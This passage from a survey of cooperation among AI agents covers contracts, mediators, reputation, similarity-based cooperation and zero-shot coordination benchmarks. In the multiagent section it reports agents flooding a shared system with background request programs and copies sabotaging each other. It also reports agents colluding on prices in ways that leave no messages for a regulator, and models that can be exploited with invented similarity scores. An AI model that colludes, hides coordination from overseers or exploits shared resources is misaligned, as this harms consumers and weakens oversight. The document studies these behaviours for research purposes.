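| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a device, five of the six models defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it kept its point in about 80% of cases.

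Comparing repetition with reputation isolates the effect of changing partners, because the chance of another round is the same in both. The average score falls from 0.59 with repetition to 0.32 with reputation, although cooperation is an equilibrium in both. Early defections explain part of the drop. In the first round with a reputation record, all models except the two Gemini versions defected in 50% to 100% of cases in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. Defection then spread, because models defected against 80% to 100% of co-players that had defected in the previous round. Cooperating also did little for an agent's reputation, since models cooperated less with agents that had just cooperated than with agents that had no history.

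The models also acted against their incentives. In the prisoner's dilemma with the simpler record, raising the chance of another round from 0.7 to 0.9 lowered the average payoff from 1.54 to 1.32, even though a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. The fuller history, which in theory helps agents tell punishment from cheating, produced less cooperation than the simpler record.

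Contracts and mediators worked best with mixed partners, probably because an agent doesn't need to share a history with its partner or predict how later partners will interpret its record. Under a well-designed contract, cooperating is the best move against anyone. Delegating to a mediator is almost as safe, but GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to do it. GPT-4o averaged 0.24 with a mediator, compared with 0.87 for Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning. Voting helped because one good proposal was often enough for the whole group. In the public goods game, 94% of proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as any other action, whatever the other agents did, compared with 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. Designing a contract for the trust game was harder, and most models succeeded only 50% to 67% of the time.

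Contracts were less useful where cooperation was already an equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues ran a stag hunt as a check. In this game, cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator, and full cooperation gives a payoff of 5. Average payoffs were 3.67 without a device, 4.33 with contracts and 4.96 with the simpler reputation record. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did little better with contracts than without, perhaps because the extra payments confused them.

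The last column of the table shows what happens if users gradually switch to the models that earn more. The simulation started with equal shares and went through 1,000 rounds, each time increasing the share of every model that scored above the average. Without a device, the little cooperation there was nearly vanished, along with GPT-4o. With repetition, mediators or contracts, cooperation became almost universal. This is good evidence that selfish competition need not destroy cooperation when the incentives are right, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar partners, because the models that cooperated badly had mostly disappeared. A model's success also depended on which other models were present. Under contracts in the public goods game, Qwen3-30B did second best in the even mix but second worst after selection.

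### A market with defecting newcomers

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested similar devices while the population changed. Eighteen agents built on DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. They bartered with their neighbours, and an agent could defect by taking a partner's goods without delivering its own. Scripted agents that always defected joined after rounds 50, 100 and 150, for a total of 16. The table shows the honest agents' average points.

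| Device | Rounds 1–50, no defectors | Rounds 151–200, 16 defectors | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Agents choose their trading links | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Automatic regulator with fines | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 206 | 189 | 852 |
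| Paying to punish others | 189 | 160 | 685 |

The mediator's lead over messages alone grew from 41 points in the first 50 rounds to 124 in the last 50. When both sides delegated a trade to the mediator, neither could cheat. Delegating took one action and cost nothing.

Unlike in CoopEval, contracts did worse than no device at all. An agent had to propose a contract, wait for a signature and then deliver, and the other side could refuse or ignore the proposal. Agents completed 2,717 trades with contracts and 12,563 with messages alone. They also breached 21.3% of the contracts that fell due, despite a 6-point penalty. CoopEval avoided these problems because one contract covered a whole game and payments were automatic.

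Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, so smaller gaps, such as the one between contracts and reputation, could be due to chance. Contracts and reputation also did worse than messages alone before any defector arrived, so the defectors can't fully explain their poor results.

### What the devices need

A reputation record works only if partners can connect it to the right agent. Suppose a partner notices a bad label with probability v and otherwise takes the agent for a good one. An agent that keeps cheating then earns 1 from partners that notice and 5 from those that don't, and cooperating is at least as good only if

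3 ≥ 5 − 4δv, that is, δv ≥ 1/2.

If the chance of continuation is 0.8, partners must notice at least 62.5% of the time for an agent to have an incentive to cooperate. If the agent moves to a platform with no access to its old record, v = 0 and that incentive disappears.

Cheats can also escape their records by taking new names. If newcomers are treated as good, this is unprofitable only if the cheat loses at least 2/δ points for each new name (2.5 points at δ = 0.8). Treating newcomers as bad prevents this but also shuts out honest newcomers. Ng and Shen's market gave every newcomer a perfect score of 1 and replaced a tenth of the score after each trade, so a newcomer that cheated five times in a row still had a score of 0.59.

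Contracts depend on someone being able to verify what each agent did. If only half of defections are detected, the payment in the earlier example must exceed 4 points instead of 2 to have the same effect. In a new environment, the relevant actions may be harder to observe, or it may be unclear which agent caused a bad result.

A contract must also work in situations its designers may not have foreseen. If the temptation payoff rises from 5 to 8, a defector facing a cooperator keeps 5.5 after paying 2.5, and mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. Multiplying all the original payoffs by ten also defeats the contract, because the payment stays at 2.5 while the gain from defecting grows to 20. Christoffersen and colleagues wrote their contracts by hand for each simulation. In one simulation, apples grow back faster when other apples are near, and the contract fined agents for eating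 an apple with fewer than four other apples around it. If apples grew back differently, that rule could punish harmless picking and miss harmful picking.

Contracts that prescribe actions are even harder to write. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) points out that they must cover every combination of actions in every possible state. Agreements to transfer rewards avoid this. For example, if each agent gives the other 40% of whatever it earns, defecting on a cooperator earns 60% of 5, or 3, which is no more than cooperating earns. The same percentage still works if all payoffs grow tenfold, but not if only the payoff for defecting on a cooperator rises.

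The mediator in the earlier example also still works if the temptation payoff rises to 8, since neither agent can defect against one that has delegated its move. But its fixed plan may no longer be the best one, because the two agents could now average 4 a round by taking turns to defect, while the plan would still give them 3. The mediator must also control the delegated moves. A trading platform can hold both sides' goods until the exchange is complete, but a mediator that can only send instructions can't stop an agent from ignoring them.

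### Commitment and disclosure without an outside party

Agents that could make binding commitments and prove it would need outside mechanisms less. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton examines whether artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with broadly human-level abilities or better, could avoid costly conflict in this way. Clifton calls a conflict costly if all the agents involved would have preferred some other outcome. Rational agents can end up in such a conflict because they can't commit to a better outcome, as in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, or because they have private information they don't want to reveal.

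A dispute between two countries over a territory worth 1 illustrates the second problem. A war costs each side 0.1. Country B wins with probability 0.8 if its army is strong and 0.2 if it is weak, and only B knows whether its army is strong. A strong B will accept no less than 0.7 of the territory, while a weak B will accept 0.1. If country A thinks the two cases are equally likely, offering 0.7 leaves it with 0.3 for certain. Offering 0.1 leaves it with 0.9 if B is weak and an expected 0.1 from war if B is strong, or 0.5 on average. A therefore makes the low offer, and a strong B fights, even though both countries would have preferred giving B three quarters of the territory to going to war.

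B could avoid the war by letting inspectors verify its army's strength. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) analyse a version in which B keeps the inspectors out because they would also discover a weak point that A could attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose conditional disclosure, where B reveals the information only if A has committed not to misuse it. They prove that agents with this ability can reach, in equilibrium, any feasible outcome that gives each agent at least as much as it could expect if the others punished it, including outcomes that waste nothing. They note that such abilities are beyond current systems.

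AGIs might acquire them by letting counterparts inspect copies of themselves, or by jointly building a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Clifton gives three reasons why this may not happen. Making an agent more transparent could take time and leave it at a disadvantage against rivals that don't do so. AI systems may become able to start destructive conflicts before they learn to inspect each other or design trustworthy successors. And the only way to find out how willing a very complex agent is to fight may be to run simulations that require too much computation.

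Better ways to make commitments would not solve every problem either. If two agents are dividing 10 points and each commits to accepting no less than 6 before learning what the other has done, they can't agree, however credible their commitments are. Clifton suggests that agents could commit in advance to bargaining again if their demands clash. Some agents might also have no wish to avoid conflict, for example because they value harm to their opponents.

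Partial progress could make matters worse, because an agent whose threats become somewhat more credible may make more of them and have to carry out enough to raise total losses.

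## How well agents can predict one another

Contracts, reputations and long relationships make cooperation more profitable. But an agent can have every incentive to cooperate and still refuse, because it doubts that the other agent will. The standard example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each hunt smaller game alone. Here "cooperate" means hunting the stag, and the row player's payoff comes first:

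| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both agents do best if both cooperate, and neither gains by defecting on a cooperator. Mutual defection is an equilibrium too, however, because a lone cooperator gets nothing. Let p be the probability that the other agent cooperates. Cooperating earns 4p on average, and defecting earns

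3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p.

Cooperating is at least as good only if 4p ≥ 2 + p, that is, p ≥ 2/3.

Suppose an agent's training partners cooperated 95% of the time. With them, cooperating earns 3.8 on average and defecting earns 2.95. The agent then meets a stranger and thinks there is a 50% chance that the stranger will cooperate. Cooperating now earns 2 on average and defecting earns 2.5, so the agent defects. Its goals and the payoffs haven't changed, and the stranger may have been willing to cooperate.

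Doubts about the other agent's doubts have the same effect. Suppose A knows that B would cooperate with a partner it trusted, but A thinks there is a 40% chance that B doesn't trust A. A then expects B to cooperate with probability 0.6, which is below the threshold of 2/3, so A defects. Designers can make cooperation less sensitive to doubt by protecting agents that cooperate alone. If a lone cooperator got 1 point instead of 0, the threshold would fall to 1/2.

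### Learning from a co-player's moves

An agent can reduce its uncertainty by watching what the other agent does. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025) reports that a strategy that inferred its co-players' mental states beat simpler fixed rules in simulated evolution and sustained cooperation across a wider range of environments and error rates.

This kind of inference is hard for language models. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had models play 50-round matches of hide-and-seek. In each round, each player chooses one of two actions. The seeker wins a point if the actions match and loses one if they differ, and the hider's payoffs are the reverse. Some opponents were programs that kept an explicit estimate of what the model would do next, so the researchers could check the model's predictions against that estimate.

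When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 correct beliefs about its opponent, the share of its choices that matched the best action rose from 66.7% to 96.3%. But the beliefs it inferred itself from the history of play were less accurate than a constant guess of 50%.

A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, had the same difficulty after training to predict opponents' moves. Its predicted probabilities were typically off by about 11 percentage points when the prompt described the type of opponent, and by about 23 points when it didn't. More training, with the description missing from half the examples, cut the mean squared error by about a third compared with training that always included it, but predictions for the simplest type of learning opponent got worse. Hide-and-seek is purely competitive, so these results concern the ability to predict, not the willingness to cooperate. Reinforcement learning can also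 produce agents that infer a co-player's strategy during play, as in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), which a later section covers.

### Similarity as a basis for prediction

If an agent knows that its co-player makes decisions the way it does, it can predict the co-player without having seen it play. This might make cooperation worthwhile even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two agents both intend to cooperate, and each thinks that if it switched to defection, the other would switch too with probability s. Defecting then earns T with probability 1 − s and P with probability s. Cooperating is at least as good if

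R ≥ (1 − s)T + sP, that is, s ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

This is the same expression as the continuation chance needed under permanent retaliation, and with the standard payoffs it is again 1/2. The partner's defection comes in the same round here, rather than in later rounds as in the repeated game.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best evidence of a good outcome, and an agent's own cooperation is good evidence that its copy is cooperating too. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes. It recommends defecting, because the agents choose separately, so neither choice affects the other, and defecting earns more whatever the copy does. Two copies that reason evidentially get 3 points each, while two that reason causally get 1 each. A causal decision theorist would reply that each cooperator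 could have earned 5 by defecting.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) avoids this dispute by analysing the people who deploy the agents. Each person submits a policy, and each policy receives a number indicating how much the two differ. The people are then playing an ordinary game, because changing a policy changes what the other agent observes.

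In one example, two agents each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each person chooses a threshold for their agent, which cooperates if the difference it observes is no greater than that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. If the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4, the gap is 1/4. The first agent then cooperates only if its noise is at most 1/4, which happens a quarter of the time. The second cooperates if its noise is at most 1/2, which happens half the time.

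If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. Suppose one person tries to gain by lowering their threshold to 1 − x, where x is at most 1/2. Their agent becomes stricter by x and also observes a gap of x, so it defects with probability 2x. The other agent observes the same gap and defects with probability x. In this game, an agent gets 3 points if the other cooperates and 1 point for its own defection, so the person who lowered the threshold now expects

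3(1 − x) + 2x = 3 − x,

which is less than 3. Lowering the threshold further doesn't help either, and raising it above 1 only makes the other agent defect more. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, although the agents meet only once and nobody enforces a contract.

Any other threshold above 0 and up to 1 is also an equilibrium if both people choose it, and so is constant defection. Agents from different equilibria can therefore clash. Two agents with thresholds of 1/2 cooperate half the time and earn 2 each. If one of them instead meets an agent with a threshold of 1, the agent with the lower threshold always defects and earns 2.5, while the other cooperates half the time and earns 0.5.

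Similarity does help agents avoid lopsided arrangements like the cycle in which only one agent ever defects. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that in symmetric games of this kind, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff, provided the measure of difference meets certain conditions. The main conditions are that the measure treats the players alike, that it rates a policy as most similar to its own copy, and that large differences reveal little about a policy.

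They also trained neural networks on a more complex dilemma, where full cooperation gave a payoff of −1 and full defection −5. In 26 runs that started from random networks, training led to mutual defection. The researchers then had each network first practise against a copy of itself and against random networks. With this preparation, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was −2.77. The networks cooperated almost fully after practising but lost some of that cooperation when they trained against each other. Oesterheld and colleagues caution that learning to tell copies from random networks may not prepare an agent to recognise an uncooperative opponent that has itself been trained.

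### Telling language models how similar they are

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models use similarity in this way. They told nine models to maximise their own points in CoopEval's one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays 2 and the similarity threshold is again 1/2. They also told each model that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to the model's own, and that the other agent saw the same information. X ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, and they collected ten answers at each level.

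Without any mention of similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With it, the models behaved as follows:

| Model | Response to the similarity score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defect at 0%; reach full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80% and keep it up to 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates most at 80%, in 70% of answers; cooperation falls to zero above that |
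| GPT-5.4 mini | Defects at every level |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both actions at every level; cooperation rises slowly |

The models' written reasoning helps explain the differences. GPT-5.4 mini argued that defection was better whatever the other agent did. Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes argued that perfect similarity was a reason to defect, because an identical agent would also see that defection was the dominant action. Models that calculated expected payoffs didn't always agree on what a dissimilar agent would do. Most assumed that it would defect, which makes cooperating the better choice when similarity is above 50%. In one answer at 80% similarity, Claude Haiku 4.5 instead assumed that a dissimilar agent would do the opposite of what Claude did. Cooperating was still better, with an expected payoff of 1.6 against 1.4 for defecting, but this assumption raises the threshold to 75%. Two agents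 that both trust a similarity score of 60% could therefore make different choices.

Kundu and colleagues varied the set-up with five of the models. Multiplying every payoff by three or ten made no qualitative difference. When they raised the payoff for mutual cooperation from 2 to 5 or 10, and the temptation payoff by the same amount, the calculated threshold fell to 20% or 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then almost always cooperated once the score reached somewhere between 10% and 30%. These three models were evidently responding to the incentives and not just to a high score.

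Changes in wording had a larger effect on some models. The researchers replaced "80% similar" with "20% different" and reworded the other scores in the same way. Gemini's behaviour hardly changed, but Gemma now cooperated only at 0% different, and Claude stopped cooperating altogether.

Cooperation was also harder with more players. In a three-player public goods game, the calculated threshold is still 50%, but DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time. In a stag hunt, most models cooperated without a score, and low scores made them more cautious. Their caution fits the earlier calculation, because evidence that a partner thinks differently is a reason to doubt it will cooperate.

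A more serious weakness is that models often acted on meaningless similarity scores. In one condition, models were told in the prompt that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls assigned to the two agents. Gemini and Claude still cooperated more when the score was higher. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored such scores, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. An agent could exploit this by inventing a high score. Even a genuine score can mislead, because a model that cooperates at 80% similarity gets nothing when it meets GPT-5.4 mini, which defects at every level.

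Kundu and colleagues also had models read another model's answers and explanations on a set of very hard exam questions, then rate how similar it was to themselves. The models tended to give high ratings, although their answers often differed. Average payoffs in the dilemma were 1.62 when the similarity score came from these ratings, but 1.02, close to mutual defection, when it was the actual rate of agreement on the exam. The higher payoffs therefore came from overestimating similarity, which helps only while the partner also overestimates it.

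Two other experiments suggest that models respond more to how they expect a partner to behave than to who the partner is. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel) analyses over 200,000 decisions by seven models and finds that they cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices they expected to match their own as with a copy of themselves. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) finds that agents that planned ahead settled into stable cooperation in simple dilemmas. The paper's explanation is that such an agent infers whether its partner behaves similarly and then treats its own decision as evidence of what the partner will do.

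### Actual similarity between models

Models can also be similar without being told that they are. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, compared the internal activity of 23 models as they processed the same texts. All 276 possible pairs, including each model paired with a copy of itself, then played eight games. In one game, a player gives a one-word hint and the other guesses a secret word. The most similar pairs guessed about 66% more words correctly than the least similar. Similar pairs also did better in a public goods game and two other games that reward anticipating the partner, but they produced less original stories and ideas. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for model size and differences in ability, but a correlation across existing models can't establish that similarity caused the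 better results.

The same trade-off appears more directly in Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues' *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026). They asked 16 models and 301 people to name, for example, any city or any colour. Some participants only had to give a valid answer, some earned a reward for matching another participant, and some for differing. The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer.

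| | People | Copies of one model | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for matching or differing | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Copies of the same model were more than twice as good as people at matching but much worse at staying apart. When they tried to give different answers, their written reasoning usually included a sensible strategy, such as picking something obscure, but they often picked the same obscure answer. Pairing different models solved most of this problem but made matching worse. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, involved the same trade-off. Telling models that they faced an exact copy changed agreement in the right direction by only about two percentage points. Agents can therefore benefit from being alike even when they don't reason well about their similarity.

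### When every copy makes the same choice

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes similar failures in larger groups in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). It had groups of agents built on the same model work in shared environments. In an early test, 30 agents started at the same time on a joint project to build a computer game. Each could name its own branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop".

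A duplicated name is easy to fix, but other coincidences did more harm. When agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. That left no cooperators to exploit, and everyone's rewards fell sharply.

In another experiment, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote background programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted only 117 jobs. Frequent requests give an agent an advantage if the others wait, but not if every agent sends them. An agent that expected its copies to act as it did would have had a reason to send fewer requests. The agents were similar enough to cooperate on that basis, but they did not act on their similarity.

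Anthropic also placed between three and eight agents in a market as sellers with identical costs and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they could not communicate directly, they read a public list of offers and matched one another's prices to the penny, which Anthropic also regards as collusion. Equal prices alone would be weak evidence of collusion, because fierce competition also leads identical sellers to charge the same price. Collusion would keep that price well above cost instead of close to it.

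Anthropic expects agents in real use to behave less uniformly, because they will have different histories and will not all run on the same model. It suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on rules, though whether this works depends on the agents' instructions and the underlying model. In an experiment described in a later section, even copies sabotaged one another when their instructions were incompatible.

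### Partners, exploiters and overseers

Predictability can help an agent's partners cooperate with it, but it can also help opponents beat it. In a stag hunt, a partner needs to be at least two-thirds sure that an agent will cooperate before it can safely do the same. In Xie and colleagues' hide-and-seek matches, Qwen2.5-72B lost an average of 13 points per match as the seeker and 16 as the hider against a program that modelled how its opponents learn. Choosing by coin toss would have broken even on average. Language models may have trouble choosing randomly, however. *Playing games with Large language models* (2025) found that the models it tested often made heavily biased choices when asked to act randomly.

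In a social dilemma, an agent can be predictable without being easy to exploit. Tit for tat is as predictable as unconditional cooperation, but it deters defection if the game is likely enough to continue. An agent that cooperates with anyone who appears similar falls between the two, because how easily it can be exploited depends on how easily others can fake similarity.

Overseers, such as developers or regulators, want to know what an agent will do before it is deployed. Za and colleagues developed a method for forecasting a model's behaviour from observations of it in five to ten other scenarios. On average, the forecasts explained about half of the variation in behaviour (R² = 0.51), and 70% in the best case. The method needs separate observations of each model, because some model families responded in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational.

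Agents may also predict one another more easily than an overseer can predict them. For example, sellers that match prices through a public list leave no messages for a regulator to find. Asking the agents what they expect may not help the overseer much. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' stated beliefs about their opponents were generally less accurate than the beliefs researchers could detect inside the models.

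## New partners and new environments in tasks with a shared goal

Agents can fail with an unfamiliar partner even when they have the same goal. The clearest tests give every agent the same reward, so no agent can gain at another's expense or by leaving the work to its partner. Any failure must then come from how the agents learned to work together, or from situations they never met in training.

Researchers study two versions of this problem. In zero-shot coordination, they look for a way to train agents separately so that the agents work well together the first time they meet. In ad hoc teamwork, they try to build an agent that can join teammates its designers do not control.

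### How self-play settles on a convention

The earlier game with two green squares can be reduced to a single choice, in which a red and a blue agent each pick up or down. Both get 1 point if they choose differently and 0 if they choose the same. If red goes up with probability a and blue with probability b, they can expect

V = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b.

Raising a changes this score at a rate of 1 − 2b, so training makes red go up more often if blue goes up less than half the time. The rate for b is 1 − 2a. An untrained pair starts near a = b = 1/2, where tiny random differences decide the outcome. If a run starts at a = 0.51 and b = 0.49, each update makes red more likely to go up and blue more likely to go down, until red always goes up and blue always goes down. A run that starts at a = 0.49 and b = 0.51 ends with red always going down and blue always going up.

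Both pairs now score 1 in every game with their own partner. Cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs, gives these scores:

| | Blue from run 1 (down) | Blue from run 2 (up) |
|---|---|---|
| **Red from run 1 (up)** | 1 | 0 |
| **Red from run 2 (down)** | 0 | 1 |

Over many runs, about half the pairs learn each convention, so a random cross-play pairing succeeds half the time, no more often than two agents choosing at random. More self-play can't help, because each pair already gets a perfect score.

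If the game has several rounds, agents can form a convention as they play. Suppose each agent repeats its choice after a success and chooses by coin toss after a failure. Two such agents lose one round on average before they make different choices, so they score about 9 in a ten-round game. Either agent would do just as well with a partner that always goes up.

### Varying the partners, the environments or both

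An older remedy is to train an agent with many partners. Write V(π, ρ; m) for the expected score of policy π with partner ρ in environment m. Population training first builds a set of partners and then looks for the π that maximises

the average of V(π, ρ; m₀) over the partners ρ, in one fixed environment m₀.

Fictitious Co-Play (2021) fills the population of training partners with self-play agents from different random starts and stages of training, so that some partners are less skilled. Later methods were designed to produce more varied partners. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) count a convention as new if it works badly with those already in the population.

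These partners usually stay fixed while the new agent trains, which can teach it the wrong way to adapt. In the ten-round game, the best response to partners that always go up or always go down is to do the opposite of the partner's last move, which scores 9.5 on average. But if two agents with this rule both start with up, they switch together every round and never score.

Cross-Environment Cooperation, which Jha and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps self-play and varies the environment. It maximises

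the average of V(π, π; m) over many generated environments m.

A generator for a cooking game takes the walls of one of five standard kitchens, places the pots, ingredients, plates and serving points at random, and sometimes rotates the result. It can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. An agent can't memorise a route for each one, so it has to learn what the task requires.

Cross-Environment Co-Play, the 2026 method of Zhang and colleagues, varies both. It first trains several partners separately, each by self-play across generated environments, and saves copies from early, middle and late in their training. It then freezes these partners and trains a new agent to maximise

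the average of V(π, ρ; m) over partners ρ and environments m, minus λL.

Here L is a penalty for failing to predict what happens next, and λ sets its weight. One part of the agent's network compresses everything the agent has observed so far into a list of numbers, z. Another part uses z and the agent's own action to assign a probability p to each possible next state. The penalty is

L = −log p(actual next state | z, own action),

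averaged over time. The next state depends partly on what the partner does at the same moment, so good predictions require z to contain information about the partner. Suppose the partner is about to go up. A network that gives this a probability of 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.69, while one that has picked up the partner's habit and gives it 0.9 incurs only 0.11.

Two other recent papers change how agents are trained and report better results with unfamiliar partners. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee et al., 2026) creates virtual environments by blocking some states, which exposes the agent to a wider range of imperfect partner behaviour. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer et al., 2026) encourages agents to attend to the same prominent objects, so that they coordinate on something any partner can see.

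### Conventions that survive a change of place

Zhang and colleagues compared these approaches in the foraging task, where two agents on a grid score only if both reach the same one of two goals and stay there. They held back some goal positions and some partners for testing. All the methods did well with familiar partners and familiar goal positions. Plain self-play and Fictitious Co-Play had trained with fixed goals and failed when the goals moved. Cross-Environment Cooperation handled new positions better than new partners. When both were new, it scored about half as much as Cross-Environment Co-Play.

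Varying the environment did not remove conventions because the agent still trained only with itself. It earns the maximum reward for any rule that both copies follow everywhere. Moving the goals rules out "go to the top right corner", but an agent could still learn "go to the goal nearer to red" in one training run and "go to the goal nearer to blue" in another. Each rule works perfectly in self-play on any grid, but in cross-play, agents from the two runs meet only if the goal nearer to red is also the goal nearer to blue.

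This seems to conflict with the 2025 results. In the game with two green squares, Jha and colleagues found that environment variety alone gave a cross-play score of 0.93 on a grid the agents had never seen, close to the 0.96 that perfect play would earn. They also tested a version with two green and two pink squares, where the agents could succeed by occupying opposite squares of either colour. This doubled the workable arrangements from two to four, and the score fell to 0.40, still higher than the 0.25 for population training and 0.08 for self-play, whose agents had trained on the test grid. Environment variety helped in both versions, but much less when there were more ways to succeed.

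Jha and colleagues had also tried to combine the two kinds of variety by making the partner's actions partly random while the kitchens changed, but average cross-play scores in the five standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28. The researchers suggest that the random partners made learning noisier and that the agents needed larger networks and more training. Cross-Environment Co-Play uses partners that have already learned to cook in many kitchens, so their behaviour varies without being arbitrary. The prediction penalty also helps, since cross-play scores in the cooking game were clearly lower without it.

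### What the standard kitchens test

Most of this research uses Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, plate it and deliver it for a shared reward. Its five standard kitchens differ in how easily the cooks can get in each other's way and how much they depend on each other.

Poor cross-play in these kitchens can come from agents seeing too few situations in training, rather than from following different conventions. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other. Bob sees the bulb and must name the animal. He can always succeed by checking whether the number is odd or even, whichever button Alice chooses. Yet agents trained by self-play failed with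 new partners, because each Bob had learned only about the buttons his own Alice used.

Gessler and colleagues tested how much of the problem in Overcooked was of this kind. They trained ten agents separately by self-play, then repeated the training but started each game from a situation that had come up when different agents played together. Each agent still trained only with itself. The table shows average scores.

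| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play, own partner | Ordinary self-play, cross-play | Varied starts, own partner | Varied starts, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

The cooks had no problem in two kitchens, even without the varied starts. In Forced Coordination, the varied starts removed almost all of the gap, so most of the failure came from unfamiliar situations. A gap of 71 points remained in Coordination Ring and 44 in Counter Circuit. In both, the cooks can go around in either direction and may have learned incompatible routes.

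This helps reconcile the two studies of environment variety. Training in many kitchens exposes an agent to many situations, and that exposure is much of what it needs for the standard kitchens. The foraging task depends more on agents choosing the same goal, and environment variety is less effective there.

In the cooking game, Zhang and colleagues found that Cross-Environment Co-Play had the highest average cross-play score across the five standard kitchens, even though it had not trained on them and the single-kitchen methods had trained on each one. In 100 other generated kitchens, the single-kitchen methods failed, and Cross-Environment Co-Play again beat Cross-Environment Cooperation. In the 2025 study, Fictitious Co-Play and another single-kitchen method had scored zero in all 100 generated test kitchens.

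However, the five standard kitchens were only partly new to the agents that trained across environments. Jha and colleagues' generator, which the later study also used, builds its kitchens from the walls of those five, so the agents had practised in rooms of the same shape. The generator excludes a kitchen only if the pots, onions, plates and serving points are all in the same places as in a standard one.

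### Playing with people

Zhang and colleagues also recruited 73 people online and assigned each to Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. After a tutorial, each person played one game of 200 time steps with each of six kinds of agent, in random order. Teams with the Cross-Environment Co-Play agent scored significantly higher than teams with any other agent. Participants rated this agent as the most adaptable, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in their way.

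The agent's internal numbers, z, partly show how it adapted. When it played with AI partners, a simple classifier could identify from z whether the partner came from early, middle or late in training, and became more accurate as the game went on. The agent also acted on this information. In one Coordination Ring situation, the upper pot needed one more onion and the right-hand pot needed two. With a skilled partner, the agent usually put its onion in the right-hand pot, which was closer. With a less skilled partner, it tended to complete the upper pot so that at least one soup would start cooking. When the agent played with people, the classifier's estimate of their skill loosely matched the experience they reported. Zhang and colleagues caution that z captures a partner's general skill, not its specific intentions.

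An earlier study with 80 people, by Jha and colleagues, used the same two kitchens. Cross-Environment Cooperation scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play but lower than E3T, a method that trains in a single kitchen with a partly random partner. People still preferred the Cross-Environment Cooperation agents, which collided with them less often. The 73-person study did not include E3T, so it is unclear whether Cross-Environment Co-Play would outscore it with people.

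### Mistaken beliefs about a partner

In many tasks, an agent must also use its partner's actions to work out what it can't see. This is the main difficulty in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and can give each other a limited number of hints. They score up to 25 points by playing cards of each colour in order, and lose all their points if they make three wrong plays.

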